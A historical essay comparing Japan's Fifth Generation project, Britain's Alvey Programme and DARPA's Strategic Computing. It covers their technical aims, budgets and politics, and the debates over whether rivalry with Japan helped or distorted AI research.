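# The national AI races of the 1980s and their effect on research priorities and reliability concerns

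## The three programmes and the computing they were built on

Between 1981 and 1984 Japan, Britain and the United States each launched a large state research programme in advanced computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Japan moved first with the Fifth Generation project, whose engineers set out to build parallel machines that reason by logic. Britain followed with the Alvey Programme, in which companies and universities collaborated on information technology research. In the United States the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Strategic Computing, a ten-year attempt at machine intelligence that cost about $1 billion. Ministers and officials presented the British and American programmes largely as answers to the Japanese one.

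The Japanese name came from the industry's habit of counting computers by generations, the first built from vacuum tubes, the second from transistors, the third from integrated circuits and the fourth from chips with many thousands of components. The fifth generation would differ in what it did for its user. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, describes the aim as a computer that would understand spoken instructions, imitate human reasoning and explain how it had reached its conclusions.

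### The state of computing in 1981

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying many hand-written if-then rules. Programmers interview the specialist, write down the rules of thumb, and leave a general-purpose reasoning program to apply them. Three rules for a mechanic's assistant show the principle:

- If the engine will not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
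- If the battery is flat and is less than a year old, then the alternator may not be charging it.
- If the alternator may not be charging the battery, then measure the charging voltage before fitting a new one.

Suppose the user reports a dead engine, dim lights and a battery six months old. The program matches the first two facts against the first rule and adds "the battery is flat" to its stock of facts. The second rule now applies, and its conclusion triggers the third. Because the program keeps a record of the rules it used, it can print them as an explanation. However, it can use only its rules and the facts it has been given. If the starter motor has failed and the lights look dim because mud covers them, the first rule still applies and the program concludes that the battery is flat.

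DARPA's planners argued that expert systems would suit military use because people could change the rules quickly when the situation changed. *Strategic Computing* (1983), their plan for the American programme, gave the example of a computer-controlled radar in a recent war. Its designers meant it to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to write a fix and get it to the front. The expert systems the planners wanted were much larger than any then running. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the standard history of the programme, existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The plan for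 a driverless vehicle called for some 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule applications a second.

Logic programming takes the same idea further and makes it a way of writing any program. The programmer writes logical statements, and the machine deduces answers from them. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, two lines are enough for a deduction:

```
needs_licence(X) :- drives(X).
drives(mariko).
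```

The first line means that anyone who drives needs a licence, and the second that Mariko drives. If a user asks whether Mariko needs a licence, the machine finds from the first line that she does if she drives. It then searches for a statement that she drives, finds it on the second line and answers yes. The programmer states what is true, and the machine finds the steps. Each step is a logical inference, and Japanese engineers rated their machines by inferences per second. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* gives two of their early targets: 30,000 for a single-processor machine of December 1983, and eventually a billion for a machine with many processors.

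Parallel processing was supposed to close that gap. An ordinary computer had one processor, which carried out instructions one after another, whereas a parallel machine divides the work among many processors running at once. Some work, such as weather forecasting, divides easily, because each processor can take a patch of the map and the programmer knows beforehand what every patch requires. Reasoning is much harder to divide, because nobody can tell in advance which rules will apply, and therefore what work there will be to share. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, described this difficulty in a May 1983 draft. In theory, logic programming offered a way around it. If a conclusion could follow from any of five rules, five processors could each try one. The Japanese project was based on combining logic programming with parallel machines.

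Formal methods, which mattered most in Britain, consist of specifying software mathematically so that one can prove it meets its specification. For example, the specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the items of the input. Testers can try only some of the possible lists, but a proof covers all of them. However, a proof cannot show that the specification correctly describes what the program should do. The logic for such proofs dated from the late 1960s, and by 1981 researchers had used it mostly on small programs.

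Better chips were a large part of why so many people thought these fields were ready to advance. Gaines notes that the number of circuits on a chip had doubled every year from 1959 to 1973 and about every eighteen months after that. Chips had also become easier to design. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto had worked out standard design rules, and Conway's students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could send off a design electronically and have a working chip within weeks. University groups could therefore hope to build experimental parallel machines instead of only describing them. Expert systems had begun to do useful work, and Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, recalls that programs for speech, images and ordinary language also showed great promise.

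But researchers had oversold AI in the 1960s and suffered for it in the 1970s, and many of the people who now said the field was ready stood to receive the money. In 1984, Frederick Brooks of the University of North Carolina and Robert Everett of the Mitre Corporation, who sat on a panel that advised the Pentagon on Strategic Computing, doubted that AI was as far along as DARPA's plan assumed. Both had led some of the largest computing projects of the preceding decades. Confidence was strongest, and best founded, about chips, and it weakened with each step from there towards machines that reason.

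### Japan, Britain and the United States

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the Fifth Generation project. Planning began in 1979, according to a National Academies Press volume, and work began in April 1982 at ICOT, the Tokyo institute that ran the project. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* gives the official aim as "new computer technology oriented toward knowledge-based information processing". Gaines saw a commercial reason for this: factories would soon make more chips than professional users could absorb, so manufacturers needed computers that anyone could use at home.

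ICOT opened with about 40 researchers on loan from industry, and the number later passed 100. Professors chaired several of its committees and ICOT kept in touch with university projects, but the company researchers did the core of the work. The arrangement suited Japan, where researchers seldom changed employers. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, judge such a temporary institute an effective way to bring them together.

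Sources differ slightly on the cost of the Fifth Generation project. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives 54.15 billion yen for 1982 to 1992, and the IPSJ Computer Museum gives the same sum in round figures. The commonly quoted total of about 57 billion yen includes a smaller follow-on phase, which is also why Nakamura and Shibuya's *Japan's technology policy* (1996) dates the project's completion to March 1995. Ishikawa's dollar figure of $416.54 million implies 130 yen to the dollar, a rate of the early 1990s. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the same budget would have been worth roughly half as many dollars.

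MITI was also paying for a second computer project, which Western journalists often confused with the Fifth Generation project. The National Superspeed Computer Project began in January 1982 and had eight years to produce a machine capable of ten billion arithmetical operations a second. This was to be a conventional supercomputer for scientific calculation, in direct competition with the American Cray and Control Data machines. The Fifth Generation project had no such target. Its planned machines most resembled the specialised computers that a few American firms sold to AI laboratories, a small market at the time.

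The Alvey Programme was named after John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it but had no part in running it. The government announced the programme in 1983 to halt the decline of the British information technology industry, and it ran from 1984 to 1990. The committee chose four main fields: advanced microelectronics, software engineering (including formal methods), the interface between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", the British term for expert systems and related technologies.

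The programme cost about £350 million, of which the state paid about £200 million and industry the rest. The typical project joined several companies with one or more universities in what officials called pre-competitive research, meaning work far enough from a saleable product that rivals could share it. Ray, who had helped to evaluate the programme, calls it a direct response to the Japanese announcement and notes that its designers modelled it on Japanese collaborative research. Such collaboration was a real change for Britain. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that before the Fifth Generation conference, European companies and universities had very little contact, even within a single country.

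Strategic Computing was run by DARPA, a small military agency that had 147 staff and a budget of $576 million in 1981. Robert Cooper, its director, and Kahn, the head of its computing office, shaped the programme. It aimed to develop a broad base of machine intelligence technology and demonstrate it on critical problems in defence. Kahn pictured the work as a pyramid, with shared facilities such as networks and chip-making services at the bottom. Above them came microelectronics, then new computer designs, then AI functions such as vision, speech and expert systems. DARPA called the general research in chips, machine design and AI the technology base, as opposed to applications, the specific systems it promised to users.

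DARPA planned three applications, one for each of the armed services. The Army was to have an autonomous land vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, reconnoitre a target and report back. The Air Force was to have a pilot's associate, a computer assistant that would help with everything from navigation to tactics. The Navy was to have a battle management system that would estimate what enemy forces were doing, suggest possible strikes and simulate their results. Cooper cared most about these applications and Kahn about the technology base, and they never fully settled whether the applications should drive the technology or the reverse.

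Under the plan, industry would build the applications, universities would do much of the AI research, and the two would collaborate on most of the design of new computers. The May 1983 draft reserved 25 to 30 per cent of the money for universities, but they received a larger share, at least at first. In 1984, the first full year, DARPA spent $49.1 million, of which 48.4 per cent went to industry, 43 per cent to universities and 8.6 per cent to government or private laboratories.

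DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in five years. The best total for the whole programme is $1,000,417,775.68, which Roland and Shiman added up from two lists of payments that the Pentagon released after a freedom of information request. This figure is inexact because the lists do not show whether the sums were commitments or money spent, and because secret funds passed in and out of the same budget. A former DARPA manager thought that the secret funds coming in and going out roughly cancelled out, so "about $1 billion" is a safe description.

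| | Fifth Generation project | Alvey Programme | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | ICOT, for MITI | A government directorate | DARPA |
| Dates | 1982–1992, with a follow-on to March 1995 | Announced 1983, ran 1984–1990 | 1983–1993 |
| Stated goal | Computers that process knowledge | A stronger British information technology industry | Machine intelligence, with uses in defence |
| Money | ¥54 billion, or about ¥57 billion with the follow-on | About £350 million | About $1 billion |
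| Who did the research | Company researchers on loan to ICOT | Joint teams from companies and universities | Industry 48.4%, universities 43%, laboratories 8.6% (in 1984) |

The sums in the table cover slightly different things. The British total includes what companies paid towards their own research. The American total counts only money added to DARPA's existing computing budget, so it understates the agency's spending on computer science in those years.

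### From Tokyo to Washington, 1981 to 1983

MITI announced its plans at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Gaines writes that the announcement came as a shock, partly because it gave AI a standing that the field did not yet have in the West. A British mission of academics, civil servants and businesspeople attended. Japan had invited Britain to join the project, but the mission concluded that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach than to take part. The government asked Alvey's committee to work out how to do this, and the committee reported in 1982.

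Cooper became director of DARPA in July 1981 and asked his staff for new ideas. That autumn Kahn suggested a large computing programme, just as the Japanese were unveiling theirs. Roland and Shiman call the timing a coincidence. Kahn already believed that his field was short of money and had plenty of research ready to exploit. He and Cooper then toured American universities and companies to gauge support. In September 1982, five months after ICOT began work, Kahn finished a first proposal for six years of research on microelectronics, supercomputers and AI, at a cost of between $648 million and $730 million.

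Cooper thought that Congress would want to see military results. Kahn's second draft, of May 1983, extended the programme to ten years and added specific applications. Conway, who had joined DARPA a month earlier, rewrote the document with a small team at Cooper's direction while Kahn was in hospital that September. The final plan is dated 28 October 1983. Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations act for 1984, which President Reagan signed on 8 December 1983, twenty-six months after the Tokyo conference.

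Other governments and firms started research programmes in the same period. *Project START*, an article in the Communications of the ACM, lists ESPRIT and MCC among the responses to "Japan's challenge". ESPRIT, the European programme of joint research in information technology, began in 1984. American companies formed MCC, a research consortium, in 1983 and funded it themselves. Ray cites one count of about 20 national programmes that followed the Japanese announcement.

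### Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, while Kahn was redrafting his proposal, Reagan announced an effort to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its opponents called it Star Wars. DARPA first described Strategic Computing to Congress about three weeks after Reagan's announcement. Many people thought the two were a single programme, or that one was being used to hide funding for the other. Their similar names added to the confusion, and Cooper says that he chose both.

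SDI and Strategic Computing were separate programmes. SDI's one mission was to stop missiles, and it had its own office within the Department of Defense. Officials created its budget by combining $1.6 billion of missile defence research from across the government with $400 million of new money. Strategic Computing stayed in DARPA, cost a small fraction of that, and dealt with computing in general and with three applications, none of them a missile shield. Most of the work that moved between them went from DARPA to SDI. Cooper gave the SDI office about $300 million of missile defence research, along with work on gallium arsenide, a chip material that withstands the effects of a nuclear explosion better than silicon. He did so partly because he expected SDI to fail and did not want it to unbalance his agency.

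The confusion between Strategic Computing and SDI had some basis. DARPA mentioned missile defence in its plan as an extreme case, in which events would move so fast that commanders would probably have to rely almost completely on automatic systems. Cooper linked the programmes more than once in testimony to Congress. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group founded in the same month as Reagan's speech, criticised both. Its arguments against one do not automatically apply to the other. A missile shield has to work the first time, against an attack that nobody can rehearse, whereas the Army can try out a reconnaissance vehicle on a test range and send it back to the workshop. An objection that rules out SDI may therefore be only a serious difficulty for Strategic Computing.

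### Three views of the rivalry

People who lived through these programmes, and historians since, have judged the rivalry in three main ways. Some think it was necessary because governments would not have paid for long-term research on this scale without a foreign competitor. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck made the best-known case for alarm in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Others think the race set the wrong goals because it rewarded dramatic promises over work on problems that researchers knew how to tackle. CPSR and its allies objected to the intended uses, arguing that no foreseeable computer could be trusted with them.

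Much of the disagreement is about facts. Was Japan really racing, and was it ahead? Did the rivalry change what researchers worked on, or only how much money they had? When critics warned that the systems would be unreliable or used for harm, did anyone running the programmes act on the warnings? And did the programmes end because the research had failed, or because they had lost the political support behind their funding?

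## The case that rivalry was needed to fund the research

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had helped create the first expert systems, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, visited ICOT in August 1982. They found forty researchers at long tables in one room, with a few small computers in a corner, but concluded that the second computer revolution was starting there and that most Americans had not noticed. Their book appeared in 1983. *The fifth generation* (1984), a long extract printed in the magazine Creative Computing, contains the main steps of their argument.

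### Knowledge as the new wealth of nations

In Adam Smith's time a country's wealth depended on land, labour and capital, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected it to depend in future on information, knowledge and intelligence. They pointed out that feeding the United States took nearly 40 per cent of its workers in 1900 and 3 per cent by the early 1980s. Labour economists expected factory work to shrink in the same way, from 25 per cent of the workforce to 4 or 5 per cent in less than fifty years. Most people would then work with information or provide services, and a machine that made them far more productive would change the whole economy.

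They thought that such machines already existed in a primitive form. They compared AI in the early 1980s to the motor industry in 1890, when craftsmen built cars by hand and only enthusiasts could keep them running. Japan meant to improve the machines and mass-produce them, as Ransom Olds and Henry Ford had done with the designs of Benz and Daimler. They noted that a car is only about ten times as fast as a walker, yet that increase in speed transformed how people live. They expected a similar jump in machine reasoning to have effects just as large.

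Japan had a strong motive to pursue advanced computing, since it had 110 million people, little farmland and almost no natural resources. Its manufacturers had already challenged American ones in cars and consumer electronics and had overtaken them in memory chips, and Gaines observed at the time that this record made Japan's computing plans credible in the West. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the Japanese government would spend about $450 million and expected companies to match or even double it. The government actually spent a little under half of the $450 million, at the 1982 exchange rate.

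But Japan had won in cars and chips by manufacturing well, which reassured some Americans because leadership in computer science depended on fundamental research. The comparison with Ford has the same weakness. Ford could mass-produce the car because others had already invented one that worked. If reasoning machines still had to be invented, skill in production would help much less.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that the United States had to act quickly because the first country to build reasoning machines would turn a small lead into a decisive one. The machines would help engineers design better products of every kind, so all of that country's industries would gain at once. Information technology was halving in price and doubling in power about every two years, so a country that waited for the market to respond might fall too far behind to catch up. They thought even partial success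 would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. Britain and France were making plans, but the United States, which had invented most of the technology, had none. "We can decide when we shall participate, not if," they wrote, and they urged the country to start at once.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the country to respond with research. Compute!'s *KIPS Super Computer* (1983) told the home-computing magazine's readers that their book was a call to arms, not a plea for trade barriers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who reviewed the book with great hostility in The New York Review of Books in October 1983, said it called for an effort on the scale of the moon landings. He quoted its warning of "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century" if the country did nothing. He also picked out a Pentagon official's remark to them that the Pentagon would pay for an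 American Fifth Generation project if someone could think of a good defence application. They had replied that there were other compelling reasons, and Weizenbaum complained that he could find none in the next forty pages. This is unfair to a book that is largely about trade and productivity, but the official's remark does show that an American with a large research proposal had to take it to the Pentagon.

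Feigenbaum made the same case to the House science committee, in testimony quoted by Roland and Shiman. He called reasoning machines inevitable and "the manifest destiny of computing". He suggested DARPA as one body that could organise a response and compared it to MITI, the ministry behind Japan's industrial success. DARPA had paid for his research for years, and he had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating, but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended substantially more.

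### Kahn's case for new money

The shortage of money that Robert Kahn complained about in his field went back to 1970, when Senator Mike Mansfield persuaded Congress to bar the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the Pentagon kept the habits it had formed. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, demanded that every proposal include milestones and a measure of success. He thought AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". At the start of the 1970s, DARPA's computing office spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied work. Under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed, while the office's total budget stayed the same.

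The federal government's share of American spending on computer research fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to half in 1965 and 15 per cent in 1979. Much of the fall came from the growth of the computer industry, which paid for its own research. But companies generally wanted results they could sell within three to five years. Kahn worried about research that took longer, and about the graduate students it trained.

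He believed that lean years had left good people and good ideas in the field unused, so extra money would quickly produce results. Estimates of the supply of researchers do not fully support his view. Physics Today's *Supercomputers*, a news report of May 1984, cites estimates that American universities had produced only 225 doctorates in computer science and engineering the previous year, that companies had hired nearly all the new graduates, and that universities were short of about 200 teachers and researchers. Money could help train more people, but this would take several years.

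Kahn also argued that chips, parallel machines and AI were all ready at the same time. Better chips would make parallel machines practical, and those machines would give AI programs the computing power they had lacked. Many researchers blamed this lack of power for the failure of AI's early promises. One estimate of the time put the human brain at 10^18 arithmetical operations a second and a computer of the late 1970s at about 2 × 10^7, which made the brain some fifty billion times faster. DARPA hoped to make machines up to ten thousand times faster at the functions that intelligent military systems needed. Even then, by the same estimate, the brain would have been millions of times faster, so AI was ready only if researchers could find useful tasks that needed far less power than a brain has.

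Japan gave Kahn an argument that people outside the field could follow. In his September 1982 proposal, he noted that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. Japan had taken only a decade to overtake American companies in memory chips. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field" and argued that the United States should not lose that lead too.

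He wanted this money on top of existing budgets. If DARPA had taken it from other computing research, the researchers who lost grants would have opposed the new projects. Additional money threatened nobody's grant, which helps to explain why researchers who doubted Feigenbaum's warnings still welcomed the programme. "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money," one participant said when asked at a 1985 conference whether the programme had succeeded.

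### Britain after the Lighthill report

The British argument started from a declining industry and researchers who seldom worked together. In *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, Stansell blames Britain's slow start on battles between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers. He credits the Alvey Committee's 1982 report with breaking the deadlock. Joint research among competing companies and universities was meant to give each company results that it could not easily have afforded alone and that its own staff would know how to use.

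This was an awkward policy for a Conservative government that generally trusted markets. Ostler (1990), a former official in the department that ran the successor programme, reasons in *The Alvey Programme* that ministers must have thought market forces would not necessarily favour Britain in information technology. When Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the programme to the House of Commons on 28 April 1983, he promised British industry "secure access to the new technology". Ostler asks who was in danger of losing access. British customers could have bought foreign computers, and British researchers and factory workers could have found jobs with foreign companies, as many later did. The people with most to lose were the managers and shareholders of British firms, and a government that wanted some control over important industries. Protecting their interests is a respectable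 reason for a programme, but a narrower one than the national survival that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had in mind.

AI had a further difficulty in Britain. In 1973 the Science Research Council, which paid for much university science, published a report on the field by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He saw value in automation for particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but he doubted that general work on intelligent robots, meant to connect the two, had achieved much. According to Ostler, administrators amplified the effect of this theoretical claim by acting on it, and support for AI as a whole suffered.

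British AI researchers who asked for money on the merits of their subject therefore had to reopen an argument they had lost. The Fifth Generation project let them avoid this by pointing out that a country with Japan's industrial record had put AI at the centre of its national computing plan, and asking whether Britain could safely ignore the field. Gaines noted that the standing AI gained from the Japanese plan brought funds with it. Ostler describes the methods used in Britain as a mixture of "panic talk" and direct payments to companies, although he accepts that there was more to Alvey than panic about the Tokyo conference. None of this answered Lighthill's criticisms, because Japanese officials could be as wrong about AI as British ones, and their confidence was evidence only to the extent that they had good grounds for it.

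### Why a rival might correct underfunding

These cases share a general argument about who pays for long-term research. Suppose a project costs £10 million and will eventually be worth £2 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain £20 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose £8 million, so each waits for another to act. If the government pays half and the ten companies divide the rest, each pays £500,000 for something worth £2 million. Alvey's joint projects followed roughly this logic.

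The government also tends to underfund such research because the benefits arrive late and are spread over so many people that few of them will campaign for it. Researchers will, but ministers discount their appeals because researchers always ask for money. A foreign rival makes the spending easier to justify politically by providing a deadline, a budget to match and the prospect of a visible defeat. On this view, rivalry brings spending closer to what the research was already worth.

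The argument is hard to reconcile with Feigenbaum and McCorduck's claim about moving first. Companies underfund long-term research because its results leak to everyone else. But if results leak, a country that comes second can use them too, and losing the race is not a disaster. If the winner can keep the results to itself, companies have good reason to pay for the research themselves. Both claims can be true if knowledge spreads easily within a country but slowly across borders, for example because it moves with trained people. Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave some reason to doubt this, since one of their arguments for an American programme was that the Japanese had a casual attitude to technological secrecy.

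### What the argument requires

Advocates can frighten a legislature without a real rival, and Cooper used Japan this way although he privately thought its project was no major threat. But the case for speed depends on a real competitor with a good chance of getting far ahead. Without one, a government that hurries accepts the drawbacks of haste and gets nothing in return. Support won by exaggeration may also disappear when the exaggeration becomes obvious.

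The case also requires that the money would not have come without the rivalry. Kahn had made a larger budget a condition of taking charge of DARPA's computing office in 1979, and by 1982, before Strategic Computing existed, the office's budget had recovered to $82 million. The Reagan administration was by then planning to double defence spending within five years, so a military research agency had good funding prospects even without competition from Japan. Still, DARPA's 1984 spending on Strategic Computing equalled about 60 per cent of the office's 1982 budget, a large addition for a research field to receive at once.

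Civilian spending also provides some evidence. For 1985 the National Science Foundation requested $47 million to give more scientists access to supercomputers. The White House budget office cut this to $20 million, but Congress, where many members feared losing the lead to Japan and Europe, added $40 million. The resulting $60 million was ten times the previous year's funding. Fear of rivals was only one reason for the increase, since scientists badly needed the machines, and the money was for conventional supercomputers, not AI. The alarm did not persuade George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, who rejected a "crash" programme and told Congress that the government would let companies choose their own technologies. Strategic Computing avoided this objection because it was a defence programme.

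American companies were also starting to fund research together. In 1982 forty of them founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation to pay for basic research in universities, and others were organising the research consortium MCC. Cooper came back from his tour of industry complaining that companies had no vision, a complaint that Roland and Shiman find hard to explain. They suspect that companies simply disliked working with the government. These ventures weaken the claim that only the state would pay for long-term research, but they support the claim about rivalry, because Japanese competition was a major reason the companies joined together.

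In Britain, the people running the Alvey programme were troubled by the question of what companies would have done without it. Bill Fawcett, who directed Alvey's work on chips, remarked that if the programme was paying GEC and Plessey, two large electronics firms, for things they would never otherwise do, then either Alvey or the firms had made a mistake. On the general argument, however, a company can be right to refuse research that is worth doing for the industry as a whole. But such research is hard to tell from work that companies refuse because it is useless.

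Finally, the researchers must be free to choose their goals. If money was short because outsiders undervalued long-term work, providing more does little good if the work must produce quick results. Kahn liked to compare research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described the American West before they crossed it. John Alvey began from the opposite position, arguing for about an hour at his committee's first meeting that it should start from the market and present something like a business case. He then gave up and agreed to organise the programme around general technologies. Ostler regretted this as a triumph of academics and planners over entrepreneurs, but in Kahn's view it was how a programme ought to begin. Kahn himself had less success with this approach because Cooper insisted on military applications.

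## The case that rivalry set the wrong goals

Cooper's military applications troubled several computer scientists who had no objection to public funding for their field. They thought the programme would commit researchers to impressive-sounding goals by dates nobody could guarantee, and draw them away from problems they had some idea how to solve. Some of them blamed the alarm about Japan for these commitments.

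### Brooks and Everett

In January 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, asked the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, to find high-priority military uses for the new computers. Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, chaired the task force. Its members disagreed so much about how soon the applications would arrive that they put many of their views in signed appendices. The board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) includes dissenting letters from Robert Everett and Frederick Brooks.

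Even the main text, which Brooks endorsed, was cautious. The task force called DARPA's use of three applications to drive the research "absolutely right", but warned that nobody yet knew exactly how to make computers see, understand speech and assess a changing battle as these applications required. A typical laboratory demonstration used 100 rules and took a day to respond, whereas a life-or-death military system would need 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second. Until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to build, so the rules alone might cost $10 million.

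Everett believed in the future of expert systems and expected autonomous machines to eventually become very important to the military, but he doubted that computers a thousand times faster would help much yet. SAGE, the American air defence network of the 1950s, had tracked over 100 aircraft and served about 60 operators with a computer that executed fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. In his experience, people used all the capacity they had, whatever the problem, and then asked for more. He trusted designers who had built something useful and wanted a faster machine to extend it, but lost confidence in those who could do nothing useful with existing equipment.

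He also thought DARPA was trying to automate the wrong jobs first. Armies have far more clerks, planners and mechanics than commanders, and automating the work of these larger groups takes less intelligence, so he would have started by replacing some of them. Tanks carried a crew of four, and even reducing that to three looked difficult. He asked how anyone who could not build a successful two-man tank could build one with no crew.

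Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, agreed with Everett and was blunter. He wrote that Strategic Computing "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He thought a good research problem had to be ripe as well as challenging. He liked the pilot's associate, provided that the Air Force put a simple version into real aircraft early and improved it from experience. He thought naval battle management was a poor choice and the driverless land vehicle the most doubtful of the three, because machine vision was far from adequate and he saw no credible way to make it so.

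He worried less about the money than about "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were either too hard for existing methods or too simplified to matter. He believed heavy spending on AI had misdirected the country's scarce computer scientists before. The task force had found only two or three expert systems in operational use after twenty years of AI research.

Brooks conceded that AI laboratories had produced major advances in time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once), networking, workstations and the programming language Lisp, and he thought these by-products justified everything the country had spent on AI. If so, a generation of scientists who failed to make a vehicle see might still do work worth funding. His fear is more convincing as a claim about the other work they could have done.

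He proposed a "super-micro", a one-chip computer similar to the Motorola 68000, a common microprocessor of the time, but 10 to 100 times as powerful. He argued that engineers could certainly build it, that every part of the military could use it, and that it could be in service by the early 1990s, sooner than anyone expected AI breakthroughs to be in wide use. American companies were already shipping about two million personal computers a year, so the military would get cheap hardware and a huge supply of software.

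One objection is that companies would build such machines anyway. Brooks agreed that they would build the chips, but he wanted the Pentagon to pay for the slower work of turning chips into complete computers and writing their basic software. His colleagues on the task force, however, defended Strategic Computing because it supported work that was too risky and slow for companies. Brooks himself noted that commercial AI software had followed military funding, while the market had led in microcomputers. His proposal was probably the better way to equip the armed forces within ten years, but it would have done little for the long-term research that Kahn wanted to protect.

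Neither letter blames Japan. Brooks "wholeheartedly" endorsed using applications to focus research, and he recommended microcomputers partly because they would help American industry compete abroad. DeLauer had not asked the task force to study international competition, and its members denied that the military programmes were "knee-jerk responses" to the Japanese ones. The letters are good evidence that DARPA had chosen some of its goals badly, but much weaker evidence that rivalry was the reason.

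### Discoveries on a timetable

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Feigenbaum's colleague at Stanford, connected the two. He wrote his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) for the magazine Reason after visiting ICOT. He studied common sense, the everyday knowledge that people seldom think to write down, such as that mud can make a headlight look dim. Common-sense reasoning was among ICOT's goals, but when he asked who there was working on it, the answer was "no-one". McCarthy doubted that the problem suited engineers on three-year loans from computer companies.

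He had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. Common sense, however, required fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule. He complained that the hope of quick applications had also lured too many students in the United States and Britain away from basic research.

McCarthy therefore rejected the moon landings as a model. The Apollo programme had a fairly precise plan from the beginning and needed no new scientific discoveries, so its managers could ruthlessly cut whatever was not in the plan. Such cuts would be disastrous in AI, because nobody could predict which research would matter. If the government imposed a single plan on industry, the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted. He pointed out that the integrated circuits of the 1980s descended from an approach that had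 failed to win government support in 1960.

He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for grants because he believed, as he wrote in an earlier draft, that new ideas mattered more than systematic work on old ones. He also mocked the idea that only one country's computer industry could survive, remarking in his notes that by journalistic convention a writer must threaten readers with death to keep their attention. But his proposal depends on having enough money for the grants, and the defenders of rivalry doubted that the money would come without the threat.

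Jack Schwartz, a New York University mathematician, took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987 and soon cut its AI spending. He thought Strategic Computing was an optimistic idea sold to Congress during the hysteria over Japan. He compared its managers to swimmers who struggle towards a chosen destination whatever the current. He wanted DARPA to act like a surfer, watching for a promising development and spending its modest budget where that development would carry it furthest. An IBM official had told him that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japan in mainframe computers, which made any government programme look tiny.

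Schwartz believed that AI was possible but that the field lacked the necessary ideas, which no amount of money could guarantee. "If you don't have the idea," he said, "you can't create it by a crash program." He compared the attempt to trying to row to the moon by adding more oarsmen.

Somebody has to pay for a field before it looks promising, and if every agency waited for signs of promise, fewer fields would develop. Choosing a promising field also takes judgement. Schwartz favoured parallel computers, one of his own research areas, but other critics of the programme would have chosen differently. In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy rejected the view that AI would advance mainly by isolating and solving sharp mathematical problems, because he thought too little of intelligence took that form. Brooks wanted young scientists to work on practical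 problems that looked mundane. An official who wished to follow the critics' advice would have found that they agreed on little besides crash programmes.

### Winning as a purpose

In his hostile review in The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum objected that a race leaves out the question of what the research is for. He granted that computers might raise productivity indefinitely, but asked what people would produce. His suggestions were video games, fancier televisions and "smarter" weapons. He added that machines would take some people's work while the right to feed a family still depended largely on having work. He asked, "Who stands to gain and who must finally pay?" and questioned whether there were really no choices except that "we" win or lose.

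He saw the same habit in schools, which responded to pupils' poor reading and writing by putting them at computers before anyone had found out why they were doing badly. He also thought the users of AI students' work would overwhelmingly be the military, and he wanted the students to know that. Students who hear only that the country must not fall behind have no reason to ask who will use their work.

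Weizenbaum's manner weakened his case. He opened by quoting the book's warning to intellectuals who ignored the computer, but he removed the reference to the computer and suggested that readers might take the passage for a speech by Goebbels. He also wrote a long attack on the book's "geriatric robot", which would listen tirelessly to an old person's stories.

Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum continued the argument in the magazine's letters pages that December. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said the robot was an obvious joke. They suggested replacing the computer with "reading and writing" in the passages Weizenbaum had quoted, since writing too had made much of the world's wickedness possible. Weizenbaum answered that someone could and would build the robot, and that it fitted naturally into the world described in the rest of the book.

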